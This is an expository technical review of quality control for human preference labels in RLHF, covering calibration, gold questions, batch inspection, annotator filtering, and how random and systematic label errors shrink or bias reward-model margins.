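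*SafeTutors* (2026), which covers the safety of AI tutors, uses a more detailed course. For each of 11 risk categories, annotators study one clearly safe example, one clearly unsafe example and one borderline example, all with worked answers. They then label a pilot set, discuss the disagreements, and need at least 80% agreement with trusted labels to continue. Online workers discuss the disagreements in a shared document, where a moderator replies. The pilot has 30 items in two stages of the project and 15 in the third. Fifteen items spread across 11 categories leave only one or two per category, which is too few to show whether an annotator has understood each category.

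In *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, annotators must match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This easily excludes people who click at random, who would pass about 0.6% of the time. It is much worse at separating moderately good annotators from very good ones:

| Test | Passes if true agreement is 70% | Passes if it is 80% | Passes if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
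| 12 of 15 correct | 30% | 65% | 94% |
| 16 of 20 correct | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 24 of 30 correct | 16% | 61% | 97% |

If all items are equally difficult and a person's errors are independent, nearly a quarter of people with a true agreement rate of 70% would pass the 20-item test, while more than a third of those exactly at the intended standard would fail. The artists reached only 80% convergence on the full set of 600 pairs. If that means a typical artist matches the consensus 80% of the time, many professional artists would fail the test too.

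### What discussion can fix

A calibration session is most useful when annotators understand the responses but apply the instructions differently. For example, in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of language models' advice, two raters independently score the same ten responses on scales from 0 to 3, then discuss any scores that differ by two or more points. They also check whether either rater consistently scores one quality too low. The round is ungraded, so raters have less reason to guess what the researchers want.

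When annotators score items before discussing them, their scores record where they disagreed. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students instead reviewed a pilot sequence together and agreed on how to score and compare insights drawn from charts. A joint review may be faster, but a confident speaker can settle a question before the others say what they would have chosen.

An afternoon of discussion cannot give annotators expertise they lack. Two people who don't know whether a medical claim is true may agree to trust the more detailed answer, which would make their labels more consistent but no more accurate. Nakano and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking annotators to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, rather than to research whether it was true. More people can make that judgment, but they miss errors in sources that look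 reliable.

A good calibration session should also preserve real differences of preference. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 pilot samples to find ambiguities and missing rules, then revising the guidelines before five people label each item. It treats the remaining disagreements as real boundary cases, partly because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ on just under 4% of items, and with fewer than five labels they could never all differ. A low rate of complete disagreement therefore doesn't rule out confusing guidelines.

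Some projects aim to record how annotators' preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries and told them to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric. Training them to agree would have removed those differences. They still needed to understand the task, but a low agreement rate was no reason to retrain them.

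### Better judgment or conformity?

Researchers working with Stiennon and colleagues reached 95% agreement after discussion. This could reflect better choices, but one person may have persuaded the other, or both may have wanted to finish.

A rise in the researchers' agreement rate doesn't by itself show how much their accuracy improved. On the main set of comparisons, their 73% agreement implies about 84% accuracy under the independent-error model. If one researcher then always gave in to the other, agreement would rise to 100% while accuracy stayed at 84%. If both instead reconsidered and still made independent errors, 95% agreement would imply about 97% accuracy.

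One way to test a calibration discussion is to have two groups discuss the same pairs separately. If both groups reached 97% accuracy and their remaining errors were independent, their verdicts would match about 95% of the time. If each group adopted one member's opinion, they would match about 73% of the time. The groups could still agree on wrong answers if the same shortcut misled both. Another test is to have annotators label new pairs alone after the session, because agreement about the discussed pairs doesn't show that they can apply the criteria to others.

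Some conformity among annotators is useful because a team has to choose how to resolve conflicts between criteria. InstructGPT's annotators prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the right label for the same pair could change with the instructions. Training can teach annotators to apply either rule consistently, but their agreement is not evidence of which rule is better for users.

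### Inspecting finished batches

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which training initially failed. The researchers worked with a labeling company to collect judgments of how helpful and harmless responses were, mostly to provocative prompts. The company selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates, using a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers still rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks.

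At first, annotators judged whether each response was safe and ranked the responses in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers about how harmful a factual error made a response and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers split the work into two stages. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

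The new guidelines settled some questions that careful reading alone could not. One response wrongly described January 6th, 2021 as the date of an election in Ukraine. It counted as safe under the guidelines because the error did not concern safety, law or morality, but annotators who did not yet know this rule could reasonably have classified it differently. A response that wrongly said a certain amount of salt was safe to eat counted as unsafe because the mistake could injure someone.

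Annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage design with an increase of about 15% in their quality tests. If that means percentage points, it accounts for more than half of the rise. But annotators also gained experience, and the company and researchers discussed questions almost daily during part of the project. Yes-or-no questions about specific harms may also be easier to agree on. The project therefore gives good evidence that the combination helped, but weaker evidence about any one part.

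The company's own reviewers checked each batch before the researchers sampled at least 10% of it. The researchers accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. They did not aim for 100% agreement because they thought it was unrealistic, expensive and likely to introduce more of their own biases. Safe RLHF, a sibling project that collected data over three rounds, used the same sample size and threshold.

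The 90% figure probably doesn't describe independent agreement on preference labels. If two annotators each match the researchers on 90% of items, they must match each other on at least 80%. In the larger released dataset, annotators agreed on about 82% of safety labels, but on only 62% of helpfulness preferences and 61% of harmlessness preferences. The threshold may have applied mainly to safety labels, or the inspectors may have seen each annotator's choice and accepted any that seemed defensible. When two responses are close, either choice could seem defensible. Inspectors can avoid being influenced this way by labeling the sample before they see the annotators' answers.

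Sampling also causes some wrong decisions. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 items and the researchers check 100 of them. The number of agreements then varies by chance, even if the inspectors never make a mistake. The table treats the checked items as independent and gives the probability that at least 90% of the sample agrees:

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing, 100 items checked | Chance of passing, 400 items checked |
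|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 88% | 33% | 12% |
| 90% | 58% | 54% |
| 92% | 82% | 94% |
| 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |

With 100 items, a batch at 85% passes about one time in ten, while a batch at 92% fails nearly one time in five. Checking 400 items makes both errors much rarer but takes four times as much work. Bad luck cannot explain the early rejections, because a batch at 70% would almost never pass with either sample size. But at the 88–92% the project later reached, chance would have decided many results if samples were this small.

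Ji and colleagues also required at least two researchers to inspect a batch before rejecting it. If each checks a separate sample of 100 and the batch fails only when both samples fall short, the chance of rejecting a batch at 92% drops from 18% to about 3%. This protects the labeling company from unlucky samples, but it also raises the chance that the developer accepts a batch at 85% from 10% to 19%.

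## Do test questions and removing annotators improve the labels?

A gold question is an item with a trusted answer that a developer hides among ordinary items to test annotators. Like entry tests, gold questions easily catch random clicking, but it takes dozens of them to tell a good annotator from a mediocre one. The evidence is weaker for removing annotators who fail such tests or often disagree with others. Removing them can change the labels considerably, but researchers have rarely shown that it improves the labels.

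### Hidden questions at Scale AI

Ziegler and colleagues left quality control in their 2019 project to the labeling company Scale AI, which had to change its usual methods to handle subjective questions and very fast turnaround. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators, who labeled many responses from the starting model. Where several of them agreed, Scale kept the item and its answer as a gold question. Freelancers then did the main labeling, with gold questions mixed in with the real ones.

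Scale continually estimated how well each freelancer handled different kinds of item. This estimate partly determined the chance that the freelancer's next item would be a gold question. Scale dropped freelancers who did badly, and sometimes also compared labels with a small number of the researchers' own answers.

The published account doesn't give Scale's formula, but a simple example shows why the amount of testing should vary. Suppose a new freelancer is equally likely to be 85% or 70% accurate. A correct answer is 1.21 times as likely from an 85% accurate annotator (0.85/0.70), while a mistake is twice as likely from a 70% accurate one (0.30/0.15), so one mistake outweighs three correct answers. After 12 gold questions, the probability that the freelancer is 85% accurate is 81% if they made one mistake and 23% if they made four. The company can safely test a freelancer with one mistake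 less often and should test one with four mistakes more.

An earlier version of the project asked for scores from 1 to 10, which made annotators harder to test. Good annotators often used the scale differently, and when most scores clustered around 7 and 8, an annotator could get past the filter with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted as annotators got used to the changing policy's responses. Asking annotators to choose the best of four responses avoids much of this, because an annotator who always picks the same position will be right only about a quarter of the time.

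Gold questions cost money without adding to the training data. Ziegler and colleagues didn't count gold questions or the labels that Scale threw away in their reported totals. They note that in a short training run these extra labels can easily outnumber the ones used for training. The extra labeling was modest in their longer runs. A company can also spread the cost by keeping reliable annotators for several projects.

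### Gold questions are easier than the real work

Test questions chosen because trusted annotators agree on them tend to be easy. Suppose that half of all pairs are clear and half are close, and that trusted annotators are right on 95% of the clear pairs and 65% of the close ones. Three of them will all agree on 86% of the clear pairs but only 32% of the close ones, so about 73% of the test questions will be clear pairs.

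Now suppose another annotator handles clear pairs well but picks at random on close ones. On the real work, this person is right 72.5% of the time, compared with 80% for a careful colleague. On the gold questions, the gap shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to about 3, partly because some of the agreed answers to close pairs are wrong. Detecting the smaller gap takes nearly five times as many questions as detecting the larger one. If the developer kept only clear pairs as gold questions, the two annotators would get the same score.

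Gold questions can also fail to catch annotators who use a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. In the 2019 project, any annotators who judged accuracy by looking for copied text could have answered many gold questions correctly. Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect or penalize this behaviour, which they attribute to the difficulty of checking labels during online collection.

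Gold questions also become outdated during training, because the policy changes while they stay the same. At first, the gold and real questions come from the same model, so annotators can't tell them apart by their responses. By the end of the summarization runs, the policy mostly copied whole sentences, so an old question with four loosely worded summaries could have stood out. An annotator who noticed could read the gold questions closely and rush the rest. Even if an annotator didn't notice, the gold questions would test them on responses unlike those in the current batch.

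Developers can avoid this by making new gold questions from each round's responses, but that takes trusted annotators' time. If each of them is right 83% of the time, three will agree on about 58% of pairs, so each usable question requires about five trusted labels. At ten minutes per comparison, 43 new questions would take about 37 hours. Every annotator could then answer the same set, though this makes it easier for them to warn one another about the questions.

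### How many questions a test needs

The number of gold questions depends mainly on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose that good annotators answer 85% of them correctly and poor ones 70%. The developer wants to flag no more than 5% of good annotators by mistake and to catch 80% of the poor ones. The standard approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.85 − 0.70)]² ≈ 42.1

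This rounds up to 43 questions. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% rates. The developer would flag anyone who gets 11 or more of the 43 questions wrong, which catches 79% of the poor annotators.

The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy and how long each annotator would have to work to answer enough gold questions. The times are calculated at ten minutes per comparison, the average in the WebGPT project.

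| Accuracy of the poor annotator | Gold questions needed | Hours if 5% of items are gold | Hours if 20% are gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | about 9 | 30 | 8 |
| 60% | about 16 | 53 | 13 |
| 70% | about 43 | 143 | 36 |
| 75% | about 91 | 303 | 76 |
| 80% | about 342 | 1,140 | 285 |

If 5% of the questions are test questions, an annotator needs more than three full-time weeks to complete the 43-question test. At 20%, it takes just under one week, but a fifth of the paid work then produces no new labels. Simpler tasks would make the test much faster. If each comparison took one minute, an annotator would finish it in about 14 hours at 5%.

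A developer who won't wait can use a shorter test, but it will miss most poor annotators. In forty hours, at ten minutes per comparison, an annotator completes 240 comparisons, of which only 12 are gold questions if the rate is 5%. Flagging anyone who gets at least five of the 12 wrong would wrongly flag about 2% of good annotators, but it would catch only 28% of those who are 70% accurate.

Repeated testing also creates false alarms. If a good annotator takes 14 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Even a single test can flag many good annotators if poor ones are uncommon. If one annotator in ten is poor and the test detects 80% of them, it correctly flags 8% of the workforce and wrongly flags 4.5%, so more than a third of the people it flags are good.

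One safeguard is to retest anyone who fails, using new questions, and remove only those who fail both tests. A good annotator's risk of removal over 14 weeks then falls from 51% to about 3%. But only 64% of poor annotators fail both tests in any one week, and the retest takes time.

A running estimate like Scale's needs fewer questions on average because the company can stop testing an annotator once the evidence is strong enough. With the same two kinds of annotator and the same error rates, a standard sequential test averages about 22 questions for a good annotator and 27 for a poor one, instead of 43 for everyone. The company still has to decide when to test again, because people can become less careful after they pass.

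### Paying for good answers

Gold questions can also determine who receives a bonus. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this with a principal-agent model, in which one party pays another whose effort it can't observe. In the model, a company offers annotators a base payment, plus a bonus if they pass a test of n gold questions. Annotators know the rule and decide how carefully to work.

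A longer test measures accuracy better, but it can also lead annotators to take less care. A good annotator might fail a short test through bad luck, so anyone who wants the bonus has to aim well above the pass mark, whereas a small margin is enough on a longer test. The company can raise the pass mark to keep effort at the level it wants, but annotators will then work closer to the mark, and some will miss the bonus despite taking the right amount of care.

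Liu, Cai and colleagues compare the company's payoff under the best such scheme with what it could achieve if it observed effort directly. They prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. If the formula held exactly for small tests, going from 25 to 100 gold questions would reduce the shortfall by a factor of only about 2.4. If annotators' effort were fixed, testing errors would shrink exponentially with n.

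Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find that as the number of test questions grows, pay that rises steadily with the score does better than a single bonus. With steadily rising pay, the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of questions, so going from 25 to 100 questions would cut it to a quarter. They prove that no other kind of contract can improve on this rate. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that steadily rising pay gives the company less control over the standard annotators choose, because there is no pass mark to aim for.

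These proofs assume that annotators dislike financial risk, that each improvement in care takes at least as much effort as the last, and that annotators respond to the contract in their own best interest. They also assume that annotators take the same care over gold questions as over everything else. In the models of preference labeling, less care always means more random choices, so the models don't cover annotators who work hard but misread the instructions, or who save time by picking the longer response. The results concern how quickly the shortfall shrinks, so a company can't use them to work out how large a bonus to offer.

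Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their theory that gold questions should have clear answers and resemble ordinary questions. They suggest choosing the pairs that an existing reward model is most certain about and having experts check the selection if possible. On most of the six datasets they tried, a reward model agreed with more than 90% of the existing labels for the 10% of pairs it was most certain about.

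The two rules conflict because the clearest pairs aren't typical of the work. Also, if a reward model is used to choose the pairs and has learned to favour long responses, its most confident predictions may be for pairs that differ greatly in length, and annotators who also favour long responses will pass the test.

The researchers tried their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 participants, these two questions looked like the others. For the remaining 45, they included an instruction to choose a particular response, like the attention checks that survey researchers often use.

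Participants who passed the realistic gold questions matched the existing labels on 92.2% of the other seven questions, and those who failed matched them on 81.1%. For the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between those who passed and those who failed was therefore 11 percentage points with the realistic questions and 7 with the attention checks.

This is weak evidence that the realistic questions work better. The 4-point difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points even if half the participants in each condition had passed, the split that would make the comparison most precise. The researchers chose all seven ordinary questions because the answers were fairly clear, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of test can identify people who are good at judging close pairs. They also offered everyone the bonus, so the experiment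 can't show whether the bonus made anyone work more carefully.

### Checking answers to close pairs

Companies could avoid the easy-question problem by having an expert check a random sample of ordinary labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this takes so many checks. Suppose an annotator reads a fraction η of the pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The probability of matching the expert is then:

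P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

c measures how strongly careful annotators and experts lean towards the same response. If both groups favour the same response on every pair and choose it 95% of the time, c is 0.81. An annotator who reads every pair then matches the expert on 90.5% of pairs, and one who reads only 80% of pairs matches on 82.4% overall. With the same error rates as before, telling these two annotators apart takes about 100 checks. If both groups choose the favoured response only 75% of the time, c falls to 0.25, the match rates fall to 62.5% and 60%, and telling the annotators apart takes about 2,300 checks.

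Real datasets mix clear and close pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels the best possible test would need to check in four such datasets, assuming the checker knew what share of people would prefer each response. For three of the datasets, the test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The researchers point out that if an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred every week, and the company might as well pay the expert to label the data.

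An alternative to test questions is to give annotators some pairs twice and check whether they make the same choice. This needs no expert and doesn't penalize annotators for unusual but consistent preferences. If careful annotators repeat 90% of their choices, someone who reads only 80% of the pairs will repeat 82%. About 105 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart.

But careful annotators may be less consistent than that. If the 68% repetition rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is typical of careful work, someone who reads only 80% of the pairs will repeat 64.4% of their labels, and the test needs about 1,060 repeated pairs. Before using repeated pairs to judge all its annotators, a developer can measure the rate for its own task by giving some to a few annotators it trusts.

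Repeated pairs are useful for finding annotators who click at random, but they can't expose a consistent shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response. If a bonus depends on consistency, that shortcut is one of the easiest ways to earn it. A developer should therefore combine repeated pairs with gold questions in which the longer response is sometimes worse.

### Does removing labels help the reward model?

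Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out annotators with lower agreement rates and found that this didn't help their reward model. Anthropic didn't filter annotators by agreement when it collected HH-RLHF. Filtering may not help, partly because it removes good labels along with bad ones. Suppose a quarter of annotators have a flip rate of 25% and the rest have a flip rate of 15%. Removing the weaker group lowers the overall flip rate from 17.5% to 15%, but it also removes a quarter of the labels, three-quarters of which were correct. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because agreement rates are too imprecise to identify the weaker group perfectly.

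Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested filtering comparisons instead of annotators. They used summary pairs from Stiennon and colleagues that several people had judged. Annotators agreed completely on some pairs, including one where all 22 votes went to a summary that clearly explained the writer's relationship with a separated but still married man. They split 11 to 11 on another pair, about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip.

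The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a balanced range of agreement levels, and one was a random selection. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one.

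They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
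| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement set was best for factual consistency but worse than the balanced and random sets for coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that pairs with obvious answers teach a reward model superficial signs of quality. When they used the reward models to train a small summarization model, the balanced set again gave the best results on an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries.

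This is useful evidence against keeping only the pairs everyone agrees on. It is weaker evidence on whether to remove careless annotators, because even careful annotators can disagree about a pair. The study covers only one task, and the random set closely resembled the balanced set because few pairs had repeated labels. The random set's good performance may matter most to a developer with little time, since that set required no filtering by agreement.

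For its HelpSteer2 dataset (2024), Nvidia collected three to five ratings of each response and kept the three that agreed best. This can remove careless outliers, but it also raises agreement automatically. If five people chose at random between two responses, at least three would always match, and keeping those three would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, but higher agreement after filtering still doesn't show that the remaining ratings are more accurate.

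### Changed labels may not be better labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report one of the largest effects of removing annotators. They studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They counted an annotator as inconsistent when their ratings of two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

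The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13-point gap as the effect of this filtering. But if the two halves were equal in size and rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

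A developer who filtered this way would get stricter labels, but the study doesn't show that they would be more accurate. Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured consistency. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. Of the 673 observations of similar prompts, 392 came from pairs in which the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating. If the filter counted differences of 15 points or more on those pairs as inconsistent, it penalized some people for noticing a real difference.

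Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether filtering improves a reward model, but their other results suggest that removing people may often be the wrong remedy. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar items they rated. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave very different scores to the same item. They judged that in 25 cases the person probably had no real preference, and that only four reflected confusion or careless reading.

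Those classifications are the researchers' own judgments, and they concern ratings rather than choices between two responses. Still, if most inconsistency comes from items that give people nothing to judge, a developer could remove those items or add a "no preference" button instead of removing annotators. Screening annotators by demographic, political or psychological characteristics wouldn't have helped much either, because these explained little of the variation in consistency.

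### Removing a person and deleting their labels

Removing an annotator and deleting the labels they have already produced are separate decisions. Removal depends on whether a replacement would do better. Replacing someone who is right 70% of the time with someone who is right 85% of the time halves the error rate on future labels. But if the flag was a false alarm, the developer has to train a new annotator for no benefit.

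Past labels from a weak annotator can still be useful. If an annotator who is right 70% of the time and one who is right 85% of the time choose the same response in a pair, and their mistakes are independent, that choice is correct 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the stronger annotator alone. If the weaker label is the only one for a pair, deleting it removes the pair from the training data. A developer loses nothing by deleting labels from someone who clicked at random. Deletion is most justified when an annotator's errors are systematic, since they don't cancel out.

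The date of the failure also matters, because an annotator who passes gold questions for two months and then starts failing has probably produced mostly useful labels. If the developer has kept dated scores, it can delete only the labels produced since the last good result, or have a trusted annotator recheck some of them first. Half of good annotators can expect to fail a test within 14 weeks, so deleting all of an annotator's labels after a single failure would waste many useful ones.

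A developer can also test the effect of deletion by training one reward model on all the labels, one without the suspect labels, and one after removing the same number of labels at random. It can then compare the models on pairs with trusted answers. The random deletion shows how much of any change comes from having less data. Removing one annotator's labels may make too small a difference to measure, so the test works better for a group of annotators who failed in the same way.

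## What do wrong labels do to a reward model?

Random flips mostly make a reward model less certain by shrinking the differences between its scores, but the better response usually still scores higher. Systematic errors can make the worse response score higher, and more labels with the same error reinforce the mistake. In published tests, most reward models kept most of their accuracy even when researchers reversed 30% of the training labels. Accuracy doesn't reflect all of the damage, though, and policies trained on noisy labels deteriorated quickly once the flip rate passed 40%.

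### How random flips shrink the margin

Suppose careful annotators would choose response A over response B with probability σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model, where Δ is the true margin between the two. Random errors then reverse some of the records, each with probability ε. The data show A as the winner if the annotator chose A and the record is right, or if the annotator chose B and the record is reversed:

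P(A recorded as better) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

With a true margin of 0.8, careful annotators choose A 69% of the time. If 20% of the records are reversed, they show A chosen only 61.4% of the time. A reward model that fits these records then learns a margin of ln(0.614/0.386), or about 0.46.

As long as ε is below one half, the recorded probability stays above 50% whenever Δ is positive, so A remains the preferred response. But the recorded probability cannot exceed 1 − ε, however much better A is, so the learnable margin is at most ln((1 − ε)/ε). The table shows the margin a reward model would learn with unlimited data.

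| Flip rate | True margin 0.8 | True margin 3 | True margin 6 | Ceiling | Labels needed for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 3.00 | 6.00 | none | 1 × |
| 10% | 0.63 | 1.83 | 2.18 | 2.20 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 0.46 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 25 × |

When a fraction ε of labels is flipped, a reward model learns small margins at about 1 − 2ε times their true size and shrinks large ones proportionally more. At a 20% flip rate, it can barely distinguish a response that is much better (a margin of 3) from one that is overwhelmingly better (a margin of 6).

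The last column follows from the same factor. On a close pair, flips multiply the recorded win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, while the random variation in a count of votes stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so each label carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one. At a 20% flip rate that is 0.36, so a developer needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many labels.

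When one response is clearly better than the other, flipped labels make it only a little harder to learn which response is better, but much harder to learn the size of the margin. With a true margin of 3 and 20% of labels flipped, the labels still favor the better response 77% of the time, but measuring the margin with the same precision takes about 11 times as many labels as it would without flips.

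When labels are flipped by more than one source, the sources' 1 − 2ε factors multiply, where ε is each source's flip rate. If a dataset already has a 25% flip rate and a software fault reverses another 10% of its labels at random, the total flip rate is 30%, not 35%, because some of the new flips correct old ones.

### Why more labels don't fix systematic error

Suppose careful annotators prefer the shorter of two responses by a margin of 0.5, and so choose it 62% of the time. Hurried annotators notice the same difference in quality but also favour length, which adds 0.8 to the longer response's score. They choose the longer one 57% of the time, because σ(0.8 − 0.5) is 0.57.

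If the errors were random flips at a rate of 20% instead, the shorter response would win 57% of the time. The longer response wins by the same margin under the length error, so the two datasets would look equally noisy. With 25 labels, the majority would favour the shorter response 77% of the time under random flips and the longer one equally often under the length error. Both figures rise to about 93% with 101 labels and to practically 100% with 1,001. Collecting more labels therefore makes a wrong majority more likely under the length error. Developers rarely collect 1,000 labels on one pair, but a reward model combines evidence from many similar pairs, which has much the same effect.

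Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same annotators wouldn't expose the problem, because a model that had learned to favour length would match those labels more often than one that had learned to favour quality.

Large errors can also go unnoticed in a widely used dataset. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with machine-generated ratings. Correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug months after the release, by inspecting examples manually.

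### Accuracy holds up better than it should

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The researchers describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong.

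The percentage of accuracy a reward model keeps after training on wrong labels overstates its robustness, because guessing is already 50% accurate. Suppose a model trained on clean labels is 70% accurate. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it is 66.5% accurate and keeps about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it is about 55% accurate and loses about three-quarters of that advantage.

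The 79% came from Meta's Llama2-7B, trained on HH-RLHF. The chat version kept 93% on that dataset. Meta had already trained the chat version partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have learned from the original labels before it was trained on the corrupted ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since the chat version also did better on a safety dataset released later (91% against 85%).

Redundancy in the data probably explains much of the resilience. By the formula above, reversing 30% of the labels leaves as much information about close pairs as 16% of the original dataset. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach more than 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset. A loss of around 5% would therefore be unsurprising. The measured losses on that dataset are somewhat worse, at 7% to 21%. A dataset of a few thousand labels has less redundancy,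 so the same flip rate should reduce accuracy more.

Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a fraction ε of the test labels are wrong, independently of the reward model's mistakes, the measured change in accuracy is the real change multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The agreement rate on HH-RLHF implied a flip rate near 25%. At that rate, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and a real loss of 10 percentage points would be measured as 5.

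Shen and colleagues also found that the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose, much as the formula suggests. This happened fastest on HH-RLHF and on LMSYS, a dataset of votes by chatbot users. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more errors to begin with.

Wrong labels can lower a reward model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and how often it is right. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them reversed. The original model was probably overconfident on the test pairs, and the noise made it more cautious. But caution can lower calibration error without improving judgment. As the paper points out, a predictor that always gives the average outcome has no calibration error. Here that would mean answering 50% for every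 pair. A developer who saw calibration improve from one round to the next would therefore need to check accuracy and margins before concluding that the model had improved.

### Wu's tests of margin, length and best-of-N

Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with about 2 billion. The average margin on held-out pairs fell to half its original size at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it lost 17.4 points and fell to chance, so the loss at 30% was about a quarter of its original advantage over chance.

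The DeBERTa figure fits the formula, since a true margin of about 2.7 would halve at a 16% flip rate. The Gemma figure does not fit, because a reward model that matched the recorded choices would lose at least half of every margin at a 25% flip rate. Wu trained each model for one pass through the data, so the clean Gemma model may not have reached the margins its labels supported. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models that also differ in architecture and learning rate are weak evidence for that.

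At 10% flips, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. About 6% of pairs must therefore have changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because two clean models trained with different random seeds also disagree on close pairs. At 30% flips, DeBERTa ranked 20% of pairs differently from the clean model.

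The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 at 10% flips and 0.29 at 30%. Random flips don't favour long responses, so a likely explanation is that they weakened what the model learned about quality, so other influences had more effect on the scores. Wu's summary gives a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but these are different measures. The 0.16 is an ordinary correlation, while the 0.39 is a rank correlation at 50% flips, where the ordinary correlation was 0.15. Wu also says that a model trained on pure noise orders its scores by length, but a rank correlation of 0.39 means that length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ranks.

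Wu used best-of-N selection to test how this affects the choice of responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The clean reward model then scored the selected responses. Selection by the clean model improved this score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as the flip rate rose, and vanished at 50%.

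Wu emphasizes that every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise, gave higher scores to its winners as N grew. This was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 random numbers is larger, on average, than the highest of two. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The result is still a useful warning, since a developer who looked only at the reward model's own scores would see steady progress whether the labels were informative or pure noise.

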